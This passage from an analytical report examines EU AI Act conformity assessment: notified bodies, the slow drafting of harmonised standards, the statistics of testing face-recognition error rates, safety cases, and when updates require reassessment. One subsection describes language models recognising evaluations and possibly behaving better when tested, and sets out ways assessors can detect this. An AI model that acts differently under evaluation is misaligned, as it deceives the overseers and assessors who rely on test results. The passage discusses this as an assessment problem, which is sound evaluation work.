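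The arrangement creates a different conflict of interest. The AI Office is also the market surveillance authority for these systems. If one of them causes harm, the Office will have to investigate a product that passed an assessment carried out in the Commission's name.

### How many bodies there are, and what they will cost

The European Commission must publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies and the activities each may carry out, according to its *Article 35* page. It keeps such lists in a public database called NANDO, where users can filter bodies by law. In early 2026, NANDO listed no bodies for the AI Act.

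Governments are partly responsible, since a company cannot apply until its country has an authority to receive the application. The deadline for creating one was 2 August 2025. A week before, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that 21 of the 27 member states had not submitted an implementing law and 13 had not announced their authorities. The study attributes the delays to disputes over who should get the powers (as in France), slow parliaments (as in Luxembourg), and the early election in Germany.

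By 17 June 2026, nine states had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the act. Twelve had a draft law, an announcement or only one of the two authorities, and six had none of these. Of the EU's five most populous countries, only Italy had designated both.

National arrangements differ widely. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications, Hungary made its accreditation authority the notifying authority, and Slovenia appointed five notifying authorities for different types of AI. Germany's cabinet proposed its telecoms and energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, in February 2026, but parliament had not passed the law by June. A late law need not block every candidate body. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* page, written before that proposal, the authorities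 that already notify bodies under product laws would do the same for AI unless legislators decided otherwise.

By October 2025, Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, was warning that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the act, Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup*. Its members have an interest in saying so, because they want the work and gain from quick designation, but the count of national authorities supports the warning. The European Commission also listed delays in designating assessment bodies among the problems when it proposed the 2026 amendments.

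The cost and duration of an assessment under Annex VII are even less certain, because neither the AI Act nor the 2026 regulation sets a price or a time limit. The act does require lower fees for smaller companies, in proportion to their size. The duration will depend mainly on the quality of the provider's documentation and on whether the notified body has to run its own tests. No body had been designated in early 2026, so there were no completed assessments on which to base estimates of price or duration.

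The shortage of notified bodies will probably affect biometric providers first. Makers of AI products have until August 2028 and may be able to use notified bodies they already know. The rules for biometric systems start eight months earlier, on 2 December 2027. Before then, a provider that has no harmonised standards to rely on needs a notified body that a working national authority has examined and designated for the right codes. That body also needs enough time to review both the provider's organisation and its AI system.

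## How European standards for high-risk AI are written and what legal effect they have

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy from high-risk systems but sets no figure. Harmonised standards should supply this kind of detail for providers and for the notified bodies that check their work. By early December 2026, the EU had cited only one such standard for high-risk AI, EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management. Its citation came more than three years after the first request for it.

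### From request to draft

CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, write these standards. CENELEC covers electrical engineering, and CEN covers most other fields. The European Commission sends them a request, which they may refuse. They accepted the first request for AI standards, from May 2023, when the act was still a proposal. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced that request to match the final act. The new request covers the same ten areas. In the table, "prEN" marks a draft.

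| Area | Article of the AI Act | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | Separate drafts on bias and on datasets |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229 series |
| Information for deployers | 13 | prEN 18229 series |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229 series |
| Accuracy | 15(3) | prEN 18229 series |
| Robustness | 15(4) | prEN 18229 series |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | prEN 18282 |
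| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 |

The Commission requires each standard to contain, where applicable, test methods and criteria that an assessor can verify objectively. Each standard also needs an annex, known as Annex Z, that matches its clauses to articles of the act and lists any relevant requirements the standard does not cover. Standards must reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. Because AI changes quickly, a standard based on accepted practice may give little guidance on the newest kinds of system.

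Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join through their national standards body, and Denmark's runs the secretariat. A working group led by Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association that represents small firms, prepared EN 18286. The European Commission told a European Ombudsman inquiry in February 2026 that seven of its officials were registered with the committee as observers. They explain the law and point out problems, but they do not vote or write the text.

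In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The level of detail matters most for certification, because an assessor cannot test a product against a vague clause.

### Enquiry, vote and citation

When the committee finishes a draft, the national standards bodies open it to public comment. For the quality management standard, that draft was CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), dated October. The German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), came out on 7 November. A formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a sales page that also tracks each standard's progress. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a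 database of technology regulation, lists the adoption date as 12 July.

The Commission then decides whether to cite the standard. In other sectors it has often hired consultants to assess standards, but for AI it planned to rely on its own AI Office and research centre. Reviewers use a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under this checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should apply to the product, not to a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 can hardly meet the last criterion, since Article 17 regulates the company and the enquiry draft had one clause on competence and another on resources. The checklist was probably written with physical products in mind.

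The European Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Citation gives providers that use the standard a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's page of questions about AI standards, an authority that doubts such a provider's compliance then bears the burden of proof. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

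### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 covers Article 17 of the AI Act, on providers' quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first harmonised standard for the act. The standard changes less for a provider preparing for an assessment than the paper's phrase "changes everything" suggests. Under the enquiry draft, a company had to assign responsibilities, control its suppliers, manage changes to its systems, monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. A firm that already runs a quality system, such as a medical device maker, could add these duties to it.

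The Commission also wanted this standard to be the main one covering the rules on technical documentation in Article 11, because it requested no separate standard for them. Other standards cover the requirements for the AI system itself, in Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15. The enquiry draft had a clause on data management, for example, but the standards on datasets and bias deal with how good the data must be. The company behind the shopping centre's face identification system could follow EN 18286 in full and still have no cited standard for measuring false matches.

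Even for Article 17, the legal effect of EN 18286 is in some doubt. In its 2025 request, the Commission described the presumption of conformity as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. Elsewhere it has treated Article 17 as a requirement for which a standard can provide that presumption. For instance, it considered the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for that role and rejected it, partly because ISO/IEC 42001 uses a different concept of risk. A provider that follows EN 18286 is probably safe in practice, because the Commission would find it awkward to challenge reliance on a standard it has cited.

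### Late drafts and a shorter procedure

The first request set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC warned of significant delays in September 2024, and the Commission accepted that the subject was complex and new. In June 2025 the Commission issued a replacement request with a deadline of 31 August, ten weeks away, which JTC 21 also missed.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025 to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each text "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry, it could be published without a formal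 vote.

When a draft skips the vote under the shorter procedure, JTC 21 deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. If a consumer group pointed out that a test for bias misses small minorities, the standard could still be published with the faulty test, even if everyone agreed with the group. The Commission's own review would then be the last chance to stop it. If the Commission cited the standard, providers could rely on the test until the revision was ready.

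CEN-CENELEC answer that the measures are exceptional and temporary, that they consulted the groups representing consumers, workers and small firms, and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. This is a fair defence of the drafting group, since somebody has to finish the text, but a less convincing one for omitting the formal vote, because people comment on a draft in the hope of changing it. According to iTeh's record, EN 18286 did go to a formal vote.

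None of the other standards in the table had been cited by early December 2026. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, was a working draft in October 2025, and iTeh Standards still listed it as under development in 2026. Its delay affects the others. For example, the enquiry draft of EN 18286 referred readers to an unfinished annex of prEN 18228 for an account of fundamental rights.

EN 18286 took a little over eleven months from the German enquiry edition to citation. At that pace, a draft entering enquiry in January 2027 would be cited in December 2027, when the rules for the listed uses begin to apply. Skipping the vote would save some time, but providers also need months to adapt their systems to a new standard. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it if drafts are still outstanding then.

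### Common specifications as the fallback

Article 41 of the act allows the Commission to write common specifications if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver inadequate standards, including standards that do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. A provider that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent, so common specifications put more pressure on companies than standards do.

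The missed deadline of August 2025 gave the Commission a reason to adopt common specifications, but in February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so. It preferred to support JTC 21 and was considering guidance to fill the gaps, though it would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance would be quicker to produce, but it carries no presumption of conformity, so a biometric provider relying on it would still need a notified body.

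The Commission had reasons to hold back from adopting common specifications. Companies that have spent years on the draft standards would object to an alternative, and the officials able to write one are largely those who review the standards. But the overlap could be short, because the act provides for common specifications to be repealed once a standard covers the same requirements. A short set for biometric systems alone would have been a reasonable precaution, since the assessment route for those systems depends on whether standards or common specifications are available.

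### What a standard can settle about accuracy

In its request, the Commission defined accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. It warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is only one possible measure. A standard must require providers to choose suitable metrics, measure them reliably, validate the results and declare them. The standard should also set metrics and tools for particular kinds of system where justified.

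A shopping centre might use cameras to recognise people it has banned. A standard can require the provider to report how often the system mistakes another visitor for a banned person (a false match) and how often it fails to recognise a banned person (a miss), with separate rates for men and women or for different age groups. It can also specify how to choose the test images, what lighting to include and how to express the uncertainty of the result. If every provider follows the same method, a buyer can compare two products, and a notified body can repeat the test.

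The acceptable rate is harder to standardise. Suppose 20,000 innocent visitors pass the cameras each day and the system wrongly matches one in 1,000 of them. Guards would approach 20 innocent people a day. With a stricter setting that wrongly matches one in 10,000, they would approach two, but the system would miss more banned people. The right balance depends on what the guards do after a match and how dangerous the banned people are. A shop that asks a visitor for a name can tolerate more false matches than one that detains people.

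For a CV-screening tool, even the choice of metric is open to dispute. Because the provider lacks data on how rejected applicants would have performed, it often measures how closely the tool agrees with past recruiters. A tool can score very well on that metric by copying the recruiters' prejudices.

JTC 21 could still set numerical limits for some uses. The request allows standards for specific biometric systems and mentions measuring accuracy "against suitably defined levels". Face identification is a good candidate because its errors are easy to count, but a single limit for everything from cameras to exam marking would be meaningless. Without such limits, the provider decides what level is appropriate as part of its own risk management. A notified body, where one is involved, may challenge that decision.

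### Who writes the standards

Experts who set a limit on false matches would be deciding how many innocent people may be stopped, and they are not elected. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests.

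The European Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The figure comes from a March 2025 questionnaire by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, whose results are behind a login. A count of experts is little guide to who does most of the drafting, and the "independents" could include the consultants whose clients the complainant wants to know about. The Commission acknowledges that it holds no official statistics and that the membership list it can see does not give professional affiliations, so neither side has proved its case.

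The Commission also argues that industry should be central to the process, because companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. It pays other groups to take part. On average, Small Business Standards receives €1.65 million a year, the consumer organisation ANEC €1.37 million, the environmental group ECOS €833,000 and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) €366,000. These sums cover standards in every field, not only AI. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, while ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance. The Commission concedes that such groups struggle with the length of the process and the cost of attending.

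The dispute is hard to settle because the process is confidential. Under CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who use information from a meeting may not reveal who else attended or whom those people work for, unless it is in the official minutes or they have consent. Internal rules keep working documents within the organisations involved. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which exists to open up the process, says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

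Corporate Europe Observatory proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude every company that provides AI, and much of the expertise with them. That is a sound objection to excluding members, but JTC 21 could publish affiliations without excluding anyone. The Commission said that someone would first have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model. According to the European Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry, the Commission had earlier cited data protection and copyright as reasons for withholding minutes.

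### Who may read them

CEN and CENELEC's national members sell standards, and the income helps fund the system. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made it harder to treat standards as ordinary commercial products. One of them, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), arose from an Irish dispute over defective crushed stone in a building. The Court held that it could interpret the harmonised standard for the stone because a cited standard forms part of EU law. It reached that view partly because the Commission closely monitors how such standards are developed.

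Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, mainly on toy safety, and the Commission refused. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people must be able to read the law that applies to them. EN 18286 has been in the same position since its citation, so anyone should be able to request a free copy from the Commission. The 2025 request for AI standards already mentions this possibility. However, requesting a copy is less convenient than downloading one, and many small providers will probably buy the standard without knowing that they could ask for it free of charge.

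The Commission reads the second ruling narrowly. It argues that a draft has no legal effect before citation, so the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or lists of participants. It adds that it must refuse access to such papers because disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests, and that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, says instead that the Court ruled on finished standards and left the question of minutes and participants undecided. The Ombudsman's reading is better because the case concerned only finished texts.

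The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work before approving it. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more open procedures and made a series of suggestions. The European Ombudsman announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

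The Ombudsman can investigate only EU institutions, so the decision clears the Commission but not CEN and CENELEC. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding. CEN and CENELEC told the inquiry that they had already done more to inform the public about AI than is customary for other standards. They cited a website, a LinkedIn group and the ETUC newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers, but none of these shows who argued for a particular clause.

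The Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the proposal includes new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which campaigns for open-source software and welcomes the plan. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the regulation, so it will probably come too late for most of the AI standards now being drafted.

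### Whether a standard can protect rights

A reproducible test of the kind the Commission's checklist calls for can measure how much a criterion disadvantages one group, but it cannot establish whether the disadvantage is justified. Under discrimination law, an employer may sometimes use such a criterion if the employer has a legitimate aim and no milder means of achieving it. Two laboratories testing whether a cable breaks at a given load should get the same answer, but judges decide whether a disadvantage is justified case by case, and two of them may disagree.

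EN 18286 deals with rights mainly through procedure. Its enquiry draft required companies to address risks to fundamental rights and added an annex on consulting the people whom a system may affect. The annex was "informative", meaning that a company can ignore it and still conform to the standard. JTC 21 could have made consultation compulsory. This would have been easy to verify, because an auditor can check whether a provider of hiring software spoke to older or disabled applicants and what it changed afterwards.

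Such procedures have some value, because a company that must write down whom its product might harm is more likely to notice the harm. But a provider could follow every step, sell a system that treats people unfairly, and then invoke the presumption of conformity against an investigating authority. The presumption covers only the AI Act's requirements and does not protect anyone from a claim under equality or data protection law. A rejected job applicant who can show discrimination could still win in court against an employer whose software met every standard.

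## What tests before deployment can show, and how long the result holds

After a provider sets an acceptable error rate, it has to show that its system meets that rate. For rare errors, this takes more testing than most buyers would guess. The result covers only the version the assessor examined, and many AI systems change within months.

### How many error-free trials a claim needs

Suppose a provider claims that its system fails in less than a proportion p of trials. An assessor runs n independent trials and sees no failure. If the true failure rate were p, each trial would succeed with probability 1 − p, and the whole run would succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The assessor wants a clean run to be unlikely for a system that bad, so they choose a small probability a, often 0.05, and require:

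(1 − p)^n ≤ a

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/a) / (−ln(1 − p)). When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is almost exactly p, so:

n ≈ ln(1/a) / p

At 95% confidence, a is 0.05. The natural logarithm of 20 is just under 3, so the assessor needs about 3/p trials, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that a system that passed has a failure rate below p.

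Face-matching software compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. To support a claimed false-match rate of 1 in 100,000, an assessor needs about 300,000 comparisons between different people with no false matches. The rate applies to each comparison, so the number of false matches depends on how many comparisons the software makes. If a shopping centre compares each of its 20,000 daily visitors with 50 banned people, it makes a million comparisons a day and can expect about ten false matches at the claimed rate.

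One false match does not disprove the claim, but it raises the number of comparisons needed to about 474,000, and two raise it to about 630,000. The assessor has to decide beforehand how many errors to allow, because adding trials until the result looks good reduces the confidence below 95%.

The error-free test can also fail systems whose providers' claims are true. A system that only just meets its claim would average three false matches in 300,000 comparisons, so it would nearly always fail. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would need a true false match rate of about 1 in 2.8 million, about 28 times lower than the claimed rate. Providers therefore do better with a longer test that allows a few errors, or with a more modest claim.

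### Ten groups, and the same faces again

An average error rate can hide a group for which the software works badly. If nine of ten equally large population groups have no false matches and the tenth has 1 in 10,000, the average is 1 in 100,000. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of the US standards institute NIST, found that false-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred.

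To support the claim for each group, the assessor needs 300,000 comparisons per group, or three million in all. Each comparison should pair two people from the same group, since strangers of similar age, sex and origin are harder to tell apart. For 95% confidence that the claim holds for all ten groups at once, a simple method is to set a at 0.005 for each group, which raises the total to 5.3 million. A provider that splits a single set of 300,000 comparisons evenly across the ten groups has 30,000 per group, enough to support a rate of 1 in 10,000.

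A small sample can yield many comparisons. Photographs of 776 people can be paired in 300,700 ways. But the formula is valid only for independent trials, and each person appears in 775 of these comparisons. If the software easily confuses one person's face with others, the false matches will cluster around that person. A sample that includes nobody with such a face may produce no false matches in all 300,700 comparisons.

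If one person in 500 has a face like that, a sample of 776 people would include no such person about one time in five. The rule of three, applied to people instead of pairs, shows only that such faces are rarer than about 1 in 260. Taking ten photographs of each person would multiply the comparisons by a hundred, but the test would still cover only 776 people.

To make 300,000 comparisons in which nobody appears twice, the provider would need 600,000 people, or six million to do the same for each of ten groups. Assessors are unlikely to insist on that, but they could more practically require the provider to report the number of different people alongside the number of comparisons, and to calculate the uncertainty from the people rather than the comparisons.

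The result weakens further if a provider studies its false matches, adjusts the system and tests it on the same faces again, because this fits the system to those faces. Fresh faces do not fully solve the problem, because a version can still pass by chance. If a provider tries fourteen versions that are each exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is slightly above half. The assessor therefore needs test images that the developers have never seen and a record of all earlier attempts.

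### The driving-miles calculation

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

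Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need methods besides test driving to establish that self-driving cars were safe before they went on sale. Aircraft certifiers, who apply even stricter limits on catastrophic failure, already relied on more than test flights.

More frequent events require far less test driving. Showing an acceptable rate of reported injuries would take about 3.9 million miles. But injuries are a good guide to deaths only if the software's fatal mistakes resemble its minor ones, and in 2016 the technology was too new for anyone to know whether they did.

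### What a good score can leave out

The arithmetic also holds only if the test resembles real use. A provider may have tested its face-matching software on passport photographs, while the shopping centre's cameras film moving people from above in poor light.

Conditions can also change after the test. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives the example of a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many more older patients than the developers had planned for. The pre-market results then come from a different mix of patients than the hospital now treats.

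Providers can reduce this problem by testing in real conditions before sale. The AI Act allows this for the listed high-risk uses, and the July 2026 amendment in the Official Journal of the European Union extended it to AI in products such as medical devices. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, lists the safeguards, which include a test plan, registration, oversight by market surveillance authorities and the informed consent of the people involved. The shopping centre would have trouble getting consent, because a banned visitor who hides his face from the cameras will not agree to take part.

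A score can also measure the wrong thing. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, discuss an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. If two people in every 1,000 had melanoma, a program that always answered "no" would be 99.8% accurate and miss every case. Accuracy gives a missed cancer and a false alarm the same weight.

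Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices behind any claim of accuracy: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what score is enough to pass. They expect the draft accuracy standard to leave the hardest of these to providers. An assessor can still examine the provider's reasons for choosing its metrics and the reported accuracy for relevant groups of people, because the technical documentation must include both.

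Most high-risk systems advise a person, and the quality of the final decision depends on both, so a test of the software alone can't show how its errors affect that decision. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

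Assessors may also not check whether the guard overrules the cameras when they are wrong. Buscemi and colleagues list seven methods for checking human oversight and classify all of them as controls, not tests. An assessor who used only these methods would know that the guard can overrule the cameras, but not whether the guard does when it is needed.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a face-matching network, a general-purpose language model may be able to detect that it is being tested, because its training text includes descriptions of tests and it can pick up cues in a prompt. If it behaves better when it detects a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in use, and running more trials will not help because they will have the same bias.

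Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model rated the test transcript as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Evaluations in 2026 found that newer models more often remarked that they were being tested, and that models could solve more hard problems without visible reasoning. A model that doesn't mention being tested may therefore still have noticed, so the lack of a remark is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

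A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. To check whether its behaviour changes, an assessor can compare its responses to otherwise similar prompts with and without the cues that reveal a test, or use records of real work instead of invented cases. For a CV-screening tool built on a language model, those records would be real applications with their usual spelling mistakes and odd formatting, rather than fifty tidy CVs that differ only in the applicant's name.

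Researchers can also weaken a model's internal signs that it recognises a test and see whether its behaviour gets worse. This requires access to the model's parameters, which a notified body can demand only when its other means have failed. Suspicion that a model recognises tests would be a good reason to demand access, because it casts doubt on all the evidence gathered without it.

### Measurements, records and safety cases

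Because no test settles every question, assessors also use evidence about how the provider works. Buscemi and colleagues sort their checks by whether they examine the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product. For robustness, they list five tests, including injecting faults and simulating attacks, and two controls, one of which confirms that backup components exist.

Measured performance is the most direct evidence, but it only covers the conditions of the test. Development records can cover more. For example, they can show that the provider investigates complaints and keeps test images away from its developers, which makes the measurements more credible. But a careful company can still build a system that does not work, so these records cannot replace a test.

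A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. For the shopping centre, the main claim might be that the cameras will rarely lead guards to stop an innocent visitor. This depends on a low false-match rate in each group, on camera images as good as those in the test, and on guards who check a match before acting. Writing out the argument lets the assessor see that the three million test comparisons support only the first of these. The second needs measurements on site, and the third needs a trial with guards.

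Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. But in 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

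Someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe will tend to collect evidence for that conclusion. An outside assessor helps if they look for what would make the argument fail. The AI Act does not require a safety case, but the technical documentation and risk management file it requires contain much of the material for one. A notified body could reasonably ask the provider to organize that material into an argument that the system is safe.

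### A trial on an emotion-recognition system

A small example of these methods in practice is Autischer and colleagues' assessment of an art installation whose software sorts faces into four emotions. The original version was right about 54% of the time, which looked acceptable in the documents. Testing showed that its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, close to the 25% that random guessing among four options would give. Its entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, was 1.38, and the maximum for four options is 1.386. The model assigned almost equal probability to all four emotions, which the accuracy figure could not have shown.

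After the team rebuilt the model and extended the data, accuracy reached 68.2%, above the team's minimum of 60%. Average confidence rose to 78.7%, which is higher than the model's accuracy. The model was therefore overconfident, which can mislead users more than open uncertainty. Autischer and colleagues nevertheless treat the rise in confidence as a gain in reliability. Buscemi and colleagues include checking whether confidence matches performance in their list of tests.

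The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The team added a third collection of photographs and halved the number of calm faces, so the two accuracy figures come from different sets of images.

The fairness result is the least convincing part. Accuracy was about 70% for white faces, 67% for Asian faces and 62% for African-American faces, and the team judged these gaps acceptable. Accuracy for people over 70 was 45.6%. The team could not find more training images of older people, noted that older people were not the installation's main audience, and passed the system on fairness. It added that the problem would have to be fixed before the system could be certified for other uses. An independent assessor might have restricted the certificate to younger visitors or refused it.

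From December 2027, a notified body would have to review such a judgement for a commercial emotion-recognition system, unless the provider could apply the missing biometric standards.

### When a change requires a new assessment

A certificate stays valid only while the system remains essentially the one the assessor examined. The AI Act treats a substantially modified system as a new one that needs a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if it is made after sale, was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, and either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or changes the system's intended purpose.

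The act's definition covers a change by which compliance "is affected", while a recital covers one that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The recital's wording would include far more updates, but only the definition is binding. It is also unclear whether an improvement counts as affecting compliance. The test in the EU's general guide to product law is whether a change creates a new hazard or raises the risk, so an update that only makes a system more accurate would not count.

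The same guide limits the cost of reassessment because, as CERRE points out, the provider does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change leaves alone. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on substantial modification, according to its *Article 96* page. CERRE recommends that they list changes that do and do not qualify, as existing EU guidance on medical software does, and wants routine updates to be exempt. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave input to CERRE's paper and would all benefit from that exemption, but the argument for it is sound, because providers would put off fixing bugs if every fix led to a new assessment.

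For hiring software under internal control, the provider alone decides whether a change is substantial, and a "no" saves it money.

### Changes agreed in advance

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale, and to its performance, do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The wording of this rule does not cover systems that learn only when the provider retrains them. Their providers can rely on the definition of substantial modification, which excludes any change planned in the initial assessment.

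The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has a more developed version. Congress wrote predetermined change control plans into law in December 2022. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, such a plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with the results that each must achieve;
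- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The FDA reviews the plan with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes it describes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. A maker of tumour-detection software might plan to retrain it for a new model of scanner, provided the retrained version finds at least as many tumours as the current one in a fresh set of scans. If it missed that target, the plan would not cover the update.

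European law requires a detailed description of planned changes and of how the system will stay compliant, but it does not prescribe a protocol like the FDA's. CERRE observes that this gives providers a strategic choice, because a broader initial assessment means fewer reassessments later. A provider could write that it will "retrain as needed to improve performance", which would cover almost any change and give an assessor nothing to check. A notified body should reject such wording and could use the three parts of the American plan as its model. Under internal control, when the provider assesses its own system, nobody outside the company reviews the plan before sale.

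### One certified system, three changes

Suppose the shopping centre's face identification system is certified, and the provider retrains it every three months on new images of the same kind. If the documentation described this retraining and set a limit, such as a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000 in every group, a retrained version within the limit needs no new assessment. The provider still has to show that each version is within the limit, which takes millions of comparisons every quarter, preferably with new faces.

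If the documentation did not mention retraining, the answer depends on whether the update affects compliance. In a similar case that CERRE treats as open, an employer retrains a hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and the tool's performance shifts slightly between groups. For the cameras, the provider should report the update, and the notified body could approve it with a supplement to the certificate if the test results are still satisfactory.

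Next, the provider replaces the underlying model with one from another supplier. The old measurements don't show how the new model performs, so this change should normally need a new assessment. Parts that have not changed, such as the logging of matches, don't need to be examined again. CERRE is more cautious about a comparable swap in the hiring tool and says that whether it needs a new assessment depends on what the initial one anticipated. A plan could in theory list the tests that any future model must pass. The notified body would then approve a model that nobody had built yet, so it would have to be very confident in those tests.

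Finally, the shopping centre starts using the cameras to record when shop staff arrive and how long their breaks last, to judge their work. The code is the same, but the system needs a new assessment because its purpose has changed from finding banned visitors to monitoring workers, which is a separate listed use. Because the shopping centre made the change, it becomes the provider and has to arrange the assessment. Under the amended Article 25, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the original provider must give the shopping centre the technical documentation, the known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

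Some changes of use are harder to classify. If the shopping centre joins a regional scheme and its list grows from 50 banned people to 5,000, the purpose and the software stay the same. But 20,000 visitors a day now produce 100 million comparisons, and about 1,000 false matches instead of ten. CERRE finds the law similarly unclear when an employer lowers the cut-off score through the vendor's settings, or extends a tool from entry-level jobs to all vacancies. A change that multiplies wrongful stops by a hundred ought to count as substantial. The provider can avoid a dispute over this by stating a maximum list size in the certified instructions.

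### Whether the updated system is still the same one

Small updates can add up. Suppose each new version raises the false-match rate by a tenth. Three million comparisons would produce about 30 false matches before one such update and 33 after it, a difference well within chance. After eight updates the rate would have more than doubled, although no single increase looked substantial. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates amounts to a major one, though it warns of the extra burden. Comparing each version with the one the assessor originally examined, rather than with the one before it, would achieve much of this with little extra work.

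Ferrario sees a deeper gap, which is that the law has no measurable test of whether an updated system is still the same one. Under the concept of substantial modification, a system stops being the same one when it gets a new purpose or an unplanned change that affects compliance, but there is no set limit on how far performance may move before that happens. In the hospital example, the provider retrains the system over about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its results, and the hospital's own engineers modify it too. The act gives an arguable case to both the provider, who insists that it is the same system because its accuracy has held steady, and the many clinicians who consider it a different one and want a full reassessment.

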